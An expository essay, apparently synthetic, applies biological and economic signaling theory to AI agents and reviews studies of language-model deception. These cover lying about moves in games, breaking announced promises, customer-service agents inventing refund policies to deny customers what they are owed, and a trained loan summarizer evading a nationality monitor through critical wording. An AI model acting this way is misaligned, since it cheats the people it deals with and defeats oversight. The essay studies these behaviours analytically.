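# Honest signaling and deception among competing AI agents

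## What a signal is, and when it counts as honest

Signaling theory is the study of communication between parties whose interests differ. Biologists developed it to explain courtship displays, threats and alarm calls, and economists developed a parallel version for hiring and trade. Both fields study why senders would tell the truth when they could gain by misleading, and what happens to communication when too many of them mislead. These questions now apply to AI agents, which are programs, mostly built on language models, that bargain, buy, sell and report on someone's behalf.

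Suppose one such agent sells headphones for a merchant and another shops for a customer. The selling agent writes that the battery lasts thirty hours, but it lasts eighteen. The buying agent cannot test the battery before it pays, so it must rely on the message. Typing "thirty" is as easy as typing "eighteen", and if "thirty" sells more headphones, every other seller has a reason to type it too. Once they all do, the number carries no information about any particular battery, and buyers do better to ignore it. Once buyers ignore it, sellers gain nothing by including it, so the claims should disappear from the listings.

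In *Bird Song and the Problem of Honest Communication* (American Scientist, 2008), the biologists William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki describe two equally strong animals that want the same nesting site. If each could honestly show how hard it was willing to fight, the less determined one could leave and both would avoid injury. But an animal that exaggerates wins contests it would otherwise lose, so exaggeration spreads, rivals evolve to ignore the display, and animals eventually stop giving it.

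Signals persist among animals, and Maynard-Smith and Harper (2003) hold in *Animal Signals* that most are reliable, because receivers would otherwise ignore them. Searcy and Nowicki looked for reliable threats among male song sparrows. They played a recording of an intruder on a male's territory, taped his singing for five minutes, then revealed a stuffed sparrow and gave him fourteen minutes to attack it. Very quiet song predicted an attack, but most of the song that seemed threatening did not.

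In 1978 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued against the older view of animal communication as a cooperative exchange of information, and proposed that senders signal to manipulate receivers. In *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, Searcy and Nowicki (2005) accept that senders are selfish but point out that the proposal leaves out the selfishness of receivers. A receiver should stop responding to a signal that, on average, gives it nothing useful.

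### Signals, cues and indices

The sender is the party that produces a message or display, and the receiver is the party that acts on it. A message or display is a signal only if it exists because of its effect on receivers. Something that informs without existing for that purpose is a cue. For example, the chemicals in human sweat are a cue because they guide mosquitoes to a meal but did not evolve to inform them. Part of a feature can be a signal even when the rest is not. Searcy and Nowicki argue that a bird's tail is not a signal, because it is for flying, but that any length beyond what flight requires is a signal if it is there to influence receivers.

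For the headphones, the battery claim is a signal. The speed of the selling agent's replies might be a cue, if it happens to reveal which model the merchant could afford. Should merchants begin to adjust the speed so as to look better funded, it becomes a signal. (Usage varies. *Signals, cues and meaning* treats signals as one kind of cue; biologists more often keep the two apart, as *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* notes.)

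An index is a signal that nobody can fake, because a physical link ties it to the quality on display. The usual example is the pitch of a call. Longer vocal folds vibrate more slowly and larger animals tend to have longer ones, so a small animal cannot easily sound big. It may still be possible, because vocal folds can vary somewhat independently of body size, and an animal might grow oversized ones, though that would take extra resources. *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty*, by Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry, distinguishes an index, which is impossible to fake, from a costly signal, which is too costly to fake. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary* also includes signals that depend on what the sender knows. A password is a familiar human example. A seller's statement about battery life is not an index of the battery's quality, since any seller can type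 it. If the statement is also non-binding and the buyer cannot check it, it is cheap talk.

### Honest on average

No signal is perfectly reliable. Female frogs of some species prefer deep croaks, and larger males croak deeper, but the correlation between size and pitch is often rather low. Searcy and Nowicki therefore require only that a signal be "honest on average", meaning that it matches the sender's real state often enough that a receiver does better by attending to it than by ignoring it.

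This standard is weak enough that a signal can meet it even when most claims are false. Let *p* be the share of "thirty hours" claims that are true, *G* what a buyer gains by acting on a true claim, and *L* what it loses by acting on a false one. Acting on the claim beats ignoring it when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain and loss are equal, more than half of the claims have to be true. If the gain is nine times the loss, only more than one in ten have to be. Alarm calls are probably close to the second case, since a bird that flees from nothing loses a few seconds of feeding, while one that ignores a real hawk may lose its life. This is why Searcy and Nowicki can hold that deceivers may even be the majority in a stable system.

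"Stable" needs a definition here. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing its own while the others keep theirs. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, a rare alternative does worse and so cannot spread. In a separating equilibrium, senders of different quality send different signals, and the receiver can tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium they all send the same one and the receiver learns nothing. Between these lies the partly honest equilibrium, in which some low-quality senders imitate the high-quality ones. (Imitation of a signal that receivers have come to trust is mimicry, and cuckoos live by it.)

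*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* gives a worked example of this mixed outcome. A male is either high-quality or low-quality, and the female cannot see which. She gets 2 from mating with a high-quality male, 0 from mating with a low-quality one, and 1 if she refuses. He gets 2 if she accepts and 1 if she refuses, whatever his quality. He can send a signal, which reduces his payoff by ¼ if he is high-quality and ½ if he is low-quality. At equilibrium, high-quality males always send the signal, low-quality males send it a third of the time, and females accept it half the time. Half of the signals are then false, which implies that a quarter of the males are high-quality.

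No player can do better by changing strategy alone. A low-quality male who signals expects 1½ minus his cost of ½, which equals the 1 he would get by staying quiet. A female who accepts a signaler has an even chance of 2 or 0, which averages 1, the same as she gets by refusing. If low-quality males lied more often, females would do better to refuse every signaler, and liars would lose ½ for no gain. If they lied less often, females would do better to accept every signaler, and low-quality males would gain by lying. Either change therefore pushes the rate of lying back toward its original level. Females, however, do no better by responding to the signal than by refusing every male. The signal is at the boundary of what counts as "honest on average", and a system can apparently remain stable there.

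The example assumes that true and false signals look identical. Often they only partly overlap, and the receiver has to choose a threshold for accepting them. A stricter buyer turns away more liars but also more honest sellers. A receiver's verification cost includes everything it uses to tell true signals from false ones, as well as what it loses by rejecting true claims. When accepting a false signal does little harm and rejecting a true one loses a lot, the best policy is a lenient threshold, which biologists call adaptive gullibility.

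As an exception to this argument, Searcy and Nowicki (2019), in *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception*, allow that an uninformative signal may exist if it exploits a bias in the receiver's senses. A buying agent with a built-in weakness for confident wording would have a similar bias.

### What counts as deception

In ordinary speech, deception requires an intent to mislead, but biologists needed a definition that would also apply to animals such as frogs. Searcy and Nowicki adopt one, called functional deception, in which deception occurs when a receiver registers a signal Y, responds in a way that benefits the sender and would be appropriate if Y meant X, and X is not the case. The requirement that the sender benefit distinguishes deception from error. A bird that mistakes a falling leaf for a hawk and scatters the flock with an alarm call has made an error, whereas one that scatters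 the flock with a false alarm and then eats the food the others left has deceived them.

Intentional deception also requires that the sender intend the receiver to form a false belief. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes this as a standard view among philosophers and distinguishes deception from lying. A footballer's feint deceives without a statement, and a novelist writes falsehoods without lying. Searcy and Nowicki leave intention aside because it doesn't change what each side gains or loses. The flock loses the same meal whether or not the caller had a plan, and the same reasoning applies to the customer with eighteen-hour headphones.

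*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, applies this approach to AI. It calls a signal deceptive when the receiver's action benefits the sender, at least potentially; the action is rational given what the receiver now believes; and that belief differs from the sender's own. The last condition is a substantial change from the animal definition, which compares the receiver's response with the facts. The survey's definition compares two beliefs, and explicitly allows that the receiver's may be true. This condition also fits poorly with the aim of avoiding claims about a model's mind, since a belief is as much a mental state as an intention is.

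The survey classifies hallucinations, in which a model fabricates content, as errors or deception depending on their pattern and effects over time. A model that invents a citation because it has no real one to offer has made an error, even if the invention happens to please a user. Fabrication becomes deception when it works like a strategy, meaning that it becomes more likely the more it is rewarded, recurs in similar contexts, and measurably changes what receivers believe and do.

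These definitions give different answers when a model states something false without representing it as false. Suppose the selling agent learned over thousands of sales to write "thirty hours" about every pair of headphones because that wording closed deals, and it stores no record of the true figure. This is deception by the animal definition, since the buyer acts on a falsehood and the seller profits. It is not deception by the formal definition in *AI Deception* if the model believes the figure, because buyer and seller then agree. If the model has no belief about battery life, the formal definition gives no answer, because there is nothing to compare with the buyer's belief. Yet the habit passes the survey's own tests for a strategic falsehood, so the survey seems to support both verdicts.

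Definitions that require knowledge and intent more clearly rule out deception by the agent. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) requires that a system misrepresent information it has, with the intent to mislead and to achieve some objective. Ward and colleagues, whose account appears in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), define intent through behavior: an agent intended an outcome if it would have chosen differently had that outcome been certain anyway. If the agent would write "thirty hours" out of habit even when the buyer was certain to believe that figure anyway, it did not intend to create the belief. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, would treat such a habit as far less strategic than a poker bluff and closer to an opossum playing dead. They reserve "strategic deception"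 for systematic attempts to cause a false belief for some end, because a strategic deceiver may work to defeat tests that would expose a habit.

Shkolnikov challenges the functional definition with a machine that flips two coins, one to decide whether it trades on inside information and the other to decide whether it admits to trading. A quarter of the time it trades and conceals the trade, and anyone who judges by the outcome alone will call it deceitful, though nothing in it favors concealment. The objection works against a definition that looks at single episodes, but less well against one that looks at the pattern, because the machine denies trading just as often when it has nothing to hide. Shkolnikov's own test for real models compares two falsehoods. Denying a trade that took place protects the gains, while confessing to one that never took place protects nothing, so a model that favors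 only the first is responding to the payoff.

A false sentence is functionally deceptive if it persists because it worked on buyers, whatever the model does or does not represent. If it came out by accident, it is an error, even if it earns a sale. This definition suits questions about competition, which depend on which signals spread, but it is poorly suited to assigning blame. Smith and colleagues find that a prompt can apparently change what a model believes, so an agent whose instructions contain the thirty-hour figure may repeat it sincerely, and the liar is the merchant who wrote them. The definition also does not help an engineer who hopes to catch deception by finding a belief that contradicts the output, since in the headphone case no such belief exists.

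### What selects among AI agents

Evolutionary stability assumes a process that keeps winning strategies and drops the rest. In animals, that process is natural selection. Genes mutate at random, and variants whose carriers leave more offspring become common. For AI agents, training, self-revision and customer choice can each play a similar role.

Gradient training comes closest to the headphone story. The training program scores a model's outputs, computes which direction of change in each of the model's many numerical parameters would improve the score, and moves them all a small step that way. Chance may affect which outputs the model tries, but the parameter changes are directed toward a better score, unlike mutations. The process also needs only a single model, not a population. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained this way, which summarized loan applications for a second copy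 of itself that made the decisions. The rewards favored certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality. The trained model described disfavored applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. Smith and colleagues cannot tell whether the model planned this as it wrote or had merely acquired a reflex, but they suspect a reflex.

An agent can also change its behavior without changing its parameters, by rewriting its instructions or the notes it carries from one deal to the next. After a lost sale, it might add an instruction to mention the battery sooner and more warmly. Because such an edit is based on a guess about why the sale failed, it can introduce a new tactic that random changes would take very long to reach. Unlike genetic inheritance, it also passes on what the agent learned while working. Rewriting alone produces only variation.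 Selection also requires the agent or its owner to keep the edits that lead to sales and delete the others.

Customers and firms choose among finished models. Like natural selection, and unlike gradient training, their choices change how common a model is without changing the model itself. The process differs from natural selection in that engineers design the variants, the copies are exact, and developers can study sales figures before they build the next version. Chen and colleagues briefly give an example in which a model indifferent to the truth produces more engaging answers, usage rises, and usage influences which model a company deploys, but they do not measure this.

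Results about equilibrium depend on payoffs, so they should carry over to any process that reliably moves agents toward higher payoffs. Results about how agents reach equilibrium, and how fast, may not carry over. Even in biology, according to *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, a population may not reach an honest equilibrium even when one exists, and may settle at a partly dishonest one. For AI agents, the outcome probably depends a good deal on who gets feedback first. The selling agent learns within seconds whether claiming "thirty hours" closed the deal, while the buying agent learns how long the battery really lasts only later, if its customer ever reports back.

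## What talk can convey when lying is free

If a seller gains from claiming "thirty hours" whatever the truth, the claim conveys nothing. Often, though, a sender's interests and a receiver's partly overlap. A merchant who pays for returns wants the customer to expect somewhat more of the headphones than they deliver, but not so much more that she sends them back. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that such a sender can convey a rough idea of the truth by cheap talk, and that the idea gets rougher as the two sides' interests move apart.

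### Crawford and Sobel's model

Let ω be the quality of the headphones, a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender knows ω and sends a message. The receiver reads it and chooses an action *a*, also between 0 and 1, such as how highly to value the headphones. Her best choice is *a* = ω. The sender wants her to choose ω + *b*, where the bias *b* measures how far their interests diverge. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between *a* and its own ideal action. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses this version of the model to test language models, and the derivation here follows that paper's.

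Exact numbers do not work as messages. Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the receiver believes whatever number she reads. A sender whose headphones rate 0.5 writes 0.6 and gets the action it wants. Once the receiver learns to subtract 0.1, the sender does better to write 0.7, so she has to subtract 0.2, and so on. Whatever rule she uses to recover the exact quality, the sender has a reason to write a higher number than she expects.

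Coarse messages can still convey true information. Suppose there are only two, "low" for a quality below 0.3 and "high" for anything above. The receiver responds to each with the average quality it stands for, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". With *b* still at 0.1, a sender at 0.25 would like her to choose 0.35. "Low" leads to an action 0.20 away from that and "high" to one 0.30 away, so the sender truthfully sends "low". A sender at 0.35 would like 0.45, and for it "high" is closer. Neither gains by lying about which side of 0.3 it is on, because the lie would lead to an action too high for the first sender and too low for the second.

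The boundary has to be at 0.3 for this to hold. A sender exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two messages, so its ideal action, the boundary plus *b*, must lie halfway between the receiver's two responses. Here 0.3 + 0.1 is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65. When there are more than two intervals, the same condition applies at every boundary, and it makes each interval 4*b* longer than the one below it. If there are *N* intervals and the lowest has length ℓ, their lengths add up to *N*ℓ + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. This total must equal 1, so

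ℓ = (1 − 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*) / *N*.

A length has to be positive, so *N* intervals are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

At *b* = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so the sender can convey at most two. At *b* = 0.05, three intervals give 0.6 and four give 1.2, so the sender can use three messages, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47. At *b* = 0.25, even two intervals give exactly 1, which fails the condition, so talk conveys nothing. The intervals widen toward the top because the sender is always tempted to claim more. The sender can therefore report low quality fairly precisely but high quality only vaguely.

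The condition sets only an upper limit on the number of intervals. Any smaller number is also an equilibrium, including a single interval, in which the sender babbles and the receiver ignores the message. Vagueness hurts both sides. At *b* = 0.1, the average loss is about 0.031 for the receiver and 0.041 for the sender. If the receiver knew the exact quality, these losses would fall to zero and 0.010. The sender would do better if it could bind itself to the exact truth, so it would gain from a penalty that made its own lies unprofitable.

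### Language models as biased senders

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight language models as senders. Four were ordinary chat models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B). The other four were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3). Each prompt gave the state, the bias and the payoff rule, and asked for one short message. The experiment covered five levels of bias, 200 states at each level and several wordings of the prompt, for a total of 39,569 calls.

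The experimenters scored how informative the messages were on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means that a message carries no information about the state, and 1 means that it identifies the state to within a twentieth of the range. The pooled figures leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its outputs.

| Bias *b* | Most intervals possible | Information at that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
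|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The messages become less informative as the bias grows, as the theory predicts, but they stay close to the maximum throughout. The models report the true state plus their bias rather than dividing the range into intervals. With a bias of 0.12, for example, they report a quality of 0.50 as "0.62". At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports fell within 0.002 of that sum. Prompts that stressed honesty and prompts that told the model to maximize its payoff produced almost the same results.

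These messages are informative but not truthful. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the exact state, while one who takes "0.62" literally does what the sender wants. Whether the exaggeration deceives anyone depends on the receiver, and the experiment used only one kind, a statistical procedure fitted to a record of messages and true states, which automatically removes the added amount. Exaggeration gained the models nothing against this receiver, and vagueness would have left them worse off, so the experiment cannot show what they would do when vagueness would benefit them. Hasani Balyani and colleagues propose testing that next.

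They also checked whether the models could play the equilibrium at all. When the prompt gave the correct number of intervals, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct one in 84 to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 managed it in 20 to 64%, and the four chat models never did. (The original analysis missed this, because it read "Interval 7" as the number 7. The figures here come from matching the text of the messages directly.)

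A model that states the right interval may have recalled it rather than calculated it, because the formula is standard and probably appears in training data. As a control, the experimenters asked for two more intervals than the bias allows. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the request and gave an interval from the correct equilibrium in 9 to 35% of messages, depending on the bias. The other models did so in at most 2%. This is some evidence that Gemini 3.5 Flash calculated the interval, but whether the other models did remains an open question.

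### Announcing a move before making it

The sender in Crawford and Sobel's game describes the world, but in many negotiations the sender describes its own conduct and can also lie about that without penalty. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, tested for this kind of lying in eight older models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Llama 3.1 70B. The model chose action A or B, then sent a free-form message to the other player, who chose last. No prompt instructed the model to deceive. Taylor and Bergen preregistered their hypotheses, ran each condition 144 times per model, and counted a message as a lie if it named one action when the model had taken the other.

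The main game was Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, messages should carry no information in equilibrium. The number of lies in 144 trials was 0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2 for Claude Haiku, 7 for Mixtral 8x7B, 23 for GPT-4 Turbo, 32 for Claude Opus, 41 each for Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, and 71 for Llama 3 70B.

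If every message named an action, a sender whose messages revealed nothing would lie half the time. Only Llama 3 70B, which lied 49% of the time, came close to that rate. A receiver who believed any of the other seven models would have won most of the games. This comparison is rough because Taylor and Bergen counted evasive messages as honest.

The models lied less when lying could not benefit them. When the other player had already chosen, so that no message could help, the total number of lies across the eight models fell from 217 to 50. In a game where every payoff was zero, it was 64. Those 64 are a useful estimate of how often a model's message and action differ by mistake, and Llama 3 70B accounts for 32 of them. They also weaken the finding that every model lied in at least one condition, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's only false messages were four in that game, and these look more like mistakes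 than deception. A reminder that lying is morally wrong cut GPT-4 Turbo's lies in Matching Pennies from 23 to 0, but Llama 3 70B's only from 71 to 58.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models break promises at a much higher rate. It tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six games with three to five players. The prompt listed what the model and the other players had publicly announced, and the model then made its real choice. Averaged over the models, the choice differed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

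Shi and colleagues sorted the broken promises by who would gain if the other players kept their word. Each rate below is a share of the scenarios in which that kind of promise-breaking was possible.

| Class | Effect on the promise-breaker | Effect on the group | Rate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No harm | 72.9% | One of two promised volunteers withdraws when one is enough |
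| Selfish | Gains | Harm | 38.4% | A player keeps tokens it had promised to a shared pool |
| Altruistic | No gain | Benefit | 27.7% | A fisher takes less than announced, so that the lake survives |
| Sabotaging | No gain | No benefit | 19.3% | A fisher takes more than announced, and the lake collapses |

In the token game, each player starts with five tokens, and the game multiplies the shared pool by 1.5 and divides it equally. If three players all contribute everything, each ends up with 7.5. A player who keeps its five while the other two contribute ends up with 10 and leaves them with 5 each. A purely self-interested player would keep its tokens every time, whatever anyone had announced. By that standard, the 38.4% rate of selfish promise-breaking is low. The models were about twice as likely to break a promise when doing so left no other player worse off.

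The 56.6% figure is also weaker evidence of deception than it seems. The experimenters assigned the promises to the models so that every model would face the same choices. No other player acted on a model's promise, because the other players' announcements were already in the prompt. Deception in the functional sense requires a signal that draws a response to the sender's benefit, but here the model sent no signal and no one responded. The experiment measures whether a model keeps to a statement that the prompt attributes to it when it is instructed to maximize its outcome. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own as well. They may be right, but a model might also be more likely to keep a promise it made itself.

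GPT-5.1 also rated the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. For most models, it rated the majority of the explanations as showing little or no awareness that a promise was involved. The models had been asked for only "brief reasoning", so the omission is weak evidence about what they took into account.

Lorè and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, seem to find the opposite, that talk has a good effect on behavior even when lying is free. Pairs of small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In one condition, they exchanged one-sentence messages before each move. The experimenters tested four models in six contexts, such as business or international relations, with 100 games per condition for each combination. They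 calculated the share of players who cooperated in each round and measured how far these ten figures strayed from a smooth curve. Messages reduced this irregularity significantly in 17 of the 24 combinations. For Qwen 2.5 7B in the business context, the irregularity fell from 0.41 to less than 0.01.

Players can lie any amount and still produce a smooth curve. For example, players who promised to cooperate in every round and always defected would produce a flat line and score as completely stable. Lorè and Heydari say they set out to measure predictability, and they count a steady but poor outcome as an improvement because an engineer can correct it. Their result is therefore consistent with the evidence on broken promises. It suggests that models respond to talk in a setting where the simplest theory predicts they would ignore it. The design cannot separate the effect of reading the other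 player's message from the effect of writing one's own.

The steadying effect has exceptions. With the randomness in the models' outputs switched off, messages made play smoother in 11 combinations, left 11 unchanged, and made play rougher in two (Falcon 3 7B and Gemma 2 9B, both in the "social" context).

### Between the customer and the company

When a company's AI agent denies a customer a refund they are owed, it may be lying to save the company money, or it may have misread the policy. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a benchmark designed to distinguish lies from mistakes. It has 112 cases in eight areas of customer service, from airline refunds to debt collection, each with a written policy and a customer record. The customer is entitled to the disputed outcome in 64 cases, and a refusal is correct in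 the other 48.

Before each conversation, the same model sees the policy and the record and answers a neutral question, such as whether this customer is entitled to a refund to the original payment method, with no customer or business objective present. The conversation counts only if the model answers correctly. The model then deals with a simulated customer, played by another language model, under one of three sets of instructions. The first contains no conflicting incentive, the second adds a private business objective that favors the company but does not mention lying, and the third tells the agent to deny the claim and invent an explanation. A judge model looks for false claims, and a lie counts only if the judge can quote the agent's exact words. On 60 conversations that two people had also labeled, the judge agreed with them about 93% of the time.

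The 18 models took part in 18,144 such interactions. Given only the business objective, they lied in about a quarter of the scored conversations on average, but the rate varied greatly between models. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 never lied, Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half. An explicit instruction raised the average to about 69%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate with distrustful customers rose from 9% to 88%. GPT-5.5 still did not lie. Without a conflicting incentive, no model with results for this control exceeded 2.1%, so confusion explains few of the lies. Outside debt collection, 82 to 96% of the lies involved an invented policy, such as a rule that opened packages do not qualify for a refund.

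The knowledge check covers only the customer's entitlement, so a model that passes it and then invents a fee or a deadline may believe the fee or deadline is real. Counting only lies from conversations in which the agent never disclosed the entitlement partly corrects for this. For the 15 models with complete records, it lowers the rate under the business objective from 21.9% to 14.7%. The check also measures what the model could state before it read the business instructions, which may change what it treats as true. The near-zero rate in the control condition makes ignorance an unlikely explanation, but a model could still come to believe the company's version.

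The customer can look up the policy, so these conversations are not quite cheap talk, but they show how a sender can usually tell the truth and still not deserve trust. Suppose an agent falsely refuses a quarter of the 64 valid claims and correctly refuses the 48 invalid ones. It issues 16 false refusals and 48 true ones, so three in four are true. A customer who accepts a true refusal saves a little time, while one who accepts a false refusal loses the refund. If the refund is worth nine times as much to her as the time saved, she should accept an agent's refusals only if more than nine in ten are true.

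KnownLieBench started the simulated customer at high, medium or low trust, which changed how readily it verified claims. The models lied at nearly the same rate at all three levels, but among the 11 models that lied often enough to compare, the share of lies that succeeded under the business objective rose from about 18% with distrustful customers to 58% with trusting ones. In theory, customers who check should also deter lying, because a lie that is likely to fail benefits the sender less. The agents had little opportunity to adapt, however, because they apparently had no direct view of the customer's trust, and in the main experiment nothing trained them on the outcome.

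In a smaller experiment, the benchmark's creators fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on its own conversations, rewarding either the outcome the customer was entitled to or the one the company preferred. The model lied significantly less when rewarded for the customer's outcome. It did not lie significantly more when rewarded for the company's, though the untrained model already lied in nearly half of the conversations and the training was on a small scale.

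### More honest than equilibrium allows

In each of these settings, most models are more honest than the theory predicts. In the Crawford–Sobel game, their messages carried 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows. In Matching Pennies, seven of eight models lied too rarely to make their messages worthless. In customer service, an agent that cared only about its company's objective would refuse every claim it could, but the average model did so in perhaps a quarter of cases. However, the differences between models are larger than any general tendency, and the theory can't explain them because it predicts behavior from payoffs, which were the same for every model.

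Equilibrium predictions assume that senders and receivers have adjusted to each other, and none of these models had. Their payoffs were mostly numbers in a prompt, and no model lost anything by telling the truth. The receiver was a fitted formula, a list of announcements or a simulated customer with fixed habits. The excess honesty therefore probably comes from the models' training, and the incentives in the games do nothing to maintain it. Receivers do well to believe such senders, but once they do, a sender gains by lying slightly more than the rest. Agents that revise their strategies after losing might discover this quickly.

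Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite laboratory studies, beginning with one by Cai and Wang in 2006, in which human senders also conveyed more information than the equilibrium allows. Human receivers do not reliably correct for a sender's bias. Lorè and Heydari review research in which receivers trusted biased senders too much, and one study in which receivers trusted them too little.

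## Costs that keep signals honest

Cheap talk conveys little when interests conflict, because a lie costs the sender no more than the truth. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* changes only this assumption in Crawford and Sobel's model. Its sender pays a cost that is scaled by a number *k* and rises more and more steeply with the size of the lie. The model is cheap talk when *k* = 0 and costly signaling when *k* is positive. In costly signaling, a signal is honest because sending it falsely costs the sender more than it gains.

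Economists and biologists separately developed the idea that costs keep signals honest in the 1970s. Economists were clear early on about which costs matter, while biologists disagreed about this for decades.

### From diplomas to peacocks

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed how education could raise a worker's wage even if it taught her nothing useful. Wagner works through a simple version in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*. An able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one is worth 1, but the employer cannot tell them apart. Reaching a level *e* of education costs the less able worker *e* and the able worker only *e*/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone at or above some required level and 1 to everyone else. Education then raises the wage by 1, so a less able worker loses by getting educated if the required level is above 1, and an able one gains if it is below 2.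 If the level is between 1 and 2, only able workers get educated, and employers can tell the two apart.

The condition behind this is that the signal must cost low-quality senders more than they would gain by it, and high-quality senders less. If *B* is what the receiver's trust is worth, and *c* is the cost of the signal, then

*c*(high) < *B*(high) and *c*(low) > *B*(low).

Suppose trust is worth 10 to every sender, and each unit of the signal costs a high type 1 and a low type 2. If receivers trust only senders who show six units, signaling costs a high type 6, which is less than the 10 it gains, but would cost a low type 12. Only high types signal, so receivers can trust the signal. The same holds for any required level between 5 and 10. Low types would also gain by signaling if the level were below 5, and nobody would signal if it were above 10.

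This argument doesn't show that receivers will settle on the lowest signal level that works. If they require nine units, a high type bears a cost of 9 to gain 10. Even the lowest level can leave all senders worse off than they would be without the signal. In Wagner's version of Spence's model, an able worker who gets educated keeps at most 1.5 after costs, and a less able one gets 1. If nobody got educated and employers paid everyone the average, each worker would get 1 plus the share of able workers, so all of them would be better off when more than half are able. According to Quanta Magazine's *Hunger Game* (2013), Carl Bergstrom and colleagues identified a similar problem in biology in 1997. Honest signals could be so costly that both sides would have done better had the signal never evolved, which makes it hard to explain how it did.

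The biologist Amotz Zahavi published his own account of costly signals in 1975. Penn and Számadó (2019) trace its history in *The Handicap Principle*. Zahavi wanted to explain ornaments such as the peacock's train, which seem to make survival harder. He proposed that this was their function, because a male who survives despite a handicap has shown his quality. He later argued that signals must be wasteful to be reliable, and that this "handicap principle" explains honest signals of every kind. In 1977 he also proposed a different idea, that males adjust their displays to what their condition allows. Most biologists accepted the handicap principle only after 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that he said supported it.

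Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, restate Grafen's model compactly. A male of quality *q*, between 0.2 and 0.8, grows a signal of size *s*, and a female responds with some willingness to mate, *r*. His payoff is

*r*^0.3 × *q*^*s*.

The second factor is his chance of survival. Each additional unit of signal multiplies it by his quality, *q*, so a male of quality 0.8 keeps 80% of his chance and a male of quality 0.2 keeps only 20%. At the honest equilibrium, the female's response equals the male's true quality, which gives a signal of *s* = 0.3 ln(ln 0.2 / ln *q*). The worst male (*q* = 0.2) grows no signal, while the best (*q* = 0.8) grows one of 0.59 and has an 88% chance of survival. If the worst male copied the best, the mating part of his payoff would rise by about half, but his chance of survival would fall from 100%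 to 39%.

### Honesty without waste

Grafen concluded that any trait that signals quality must be a handicap. Penn and Számadó argue that his model supports only Zahavi's 1977 idea. Each male in the model invests the amount that is best for him, which is the opposite of waste. The signal is honest because the same investment would harm a weaker male more. They also object that the original hypothesis never explained how a cost makes a signal honest. In the example with 10 at stake, if the signal cost both types 6, both would still send it and receivers would learn nothing.

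An honest signal may cost its sender nothing. Lachmann and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme case, in which an animal can signal any quality up to its own at no cost but dies if it signals a higher one. Every animal then signals its true quality. Similarly, a signal that costs low types 12 and high types nothing separates them just as well as one that costs them 12 and 6 respectively. The honest sender in the earlier example had to incur a cost of at least 5 only because each unit cost it half as much as it cost a liar.

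*Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* extends this result to signals that vary continuously. Let *z* be the amount of some resource that a sender gets by signaling, and *ẑ* the amount an honest signal would get. The sender's benefit *B*(*z*) rises with *z*, so something has to offset the gain from asking for more. Near the honest point, the sender's total payoff must look like

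*B*(*ẑ*) + *D*(*q*) − *ε*(*z* − *ẑ*)²,

where *ε* is positive. The last term penalizes any departure from honesty. *D*(*q*) is what an honest sender of quality *q* pays or receives for the signal itself. It raises or lowers the whole curve without moving the peak, so it can be negative, zero or positive. A sender that is free to stay silent adds a limit, since it will not pay more for the signal than the signal earns.

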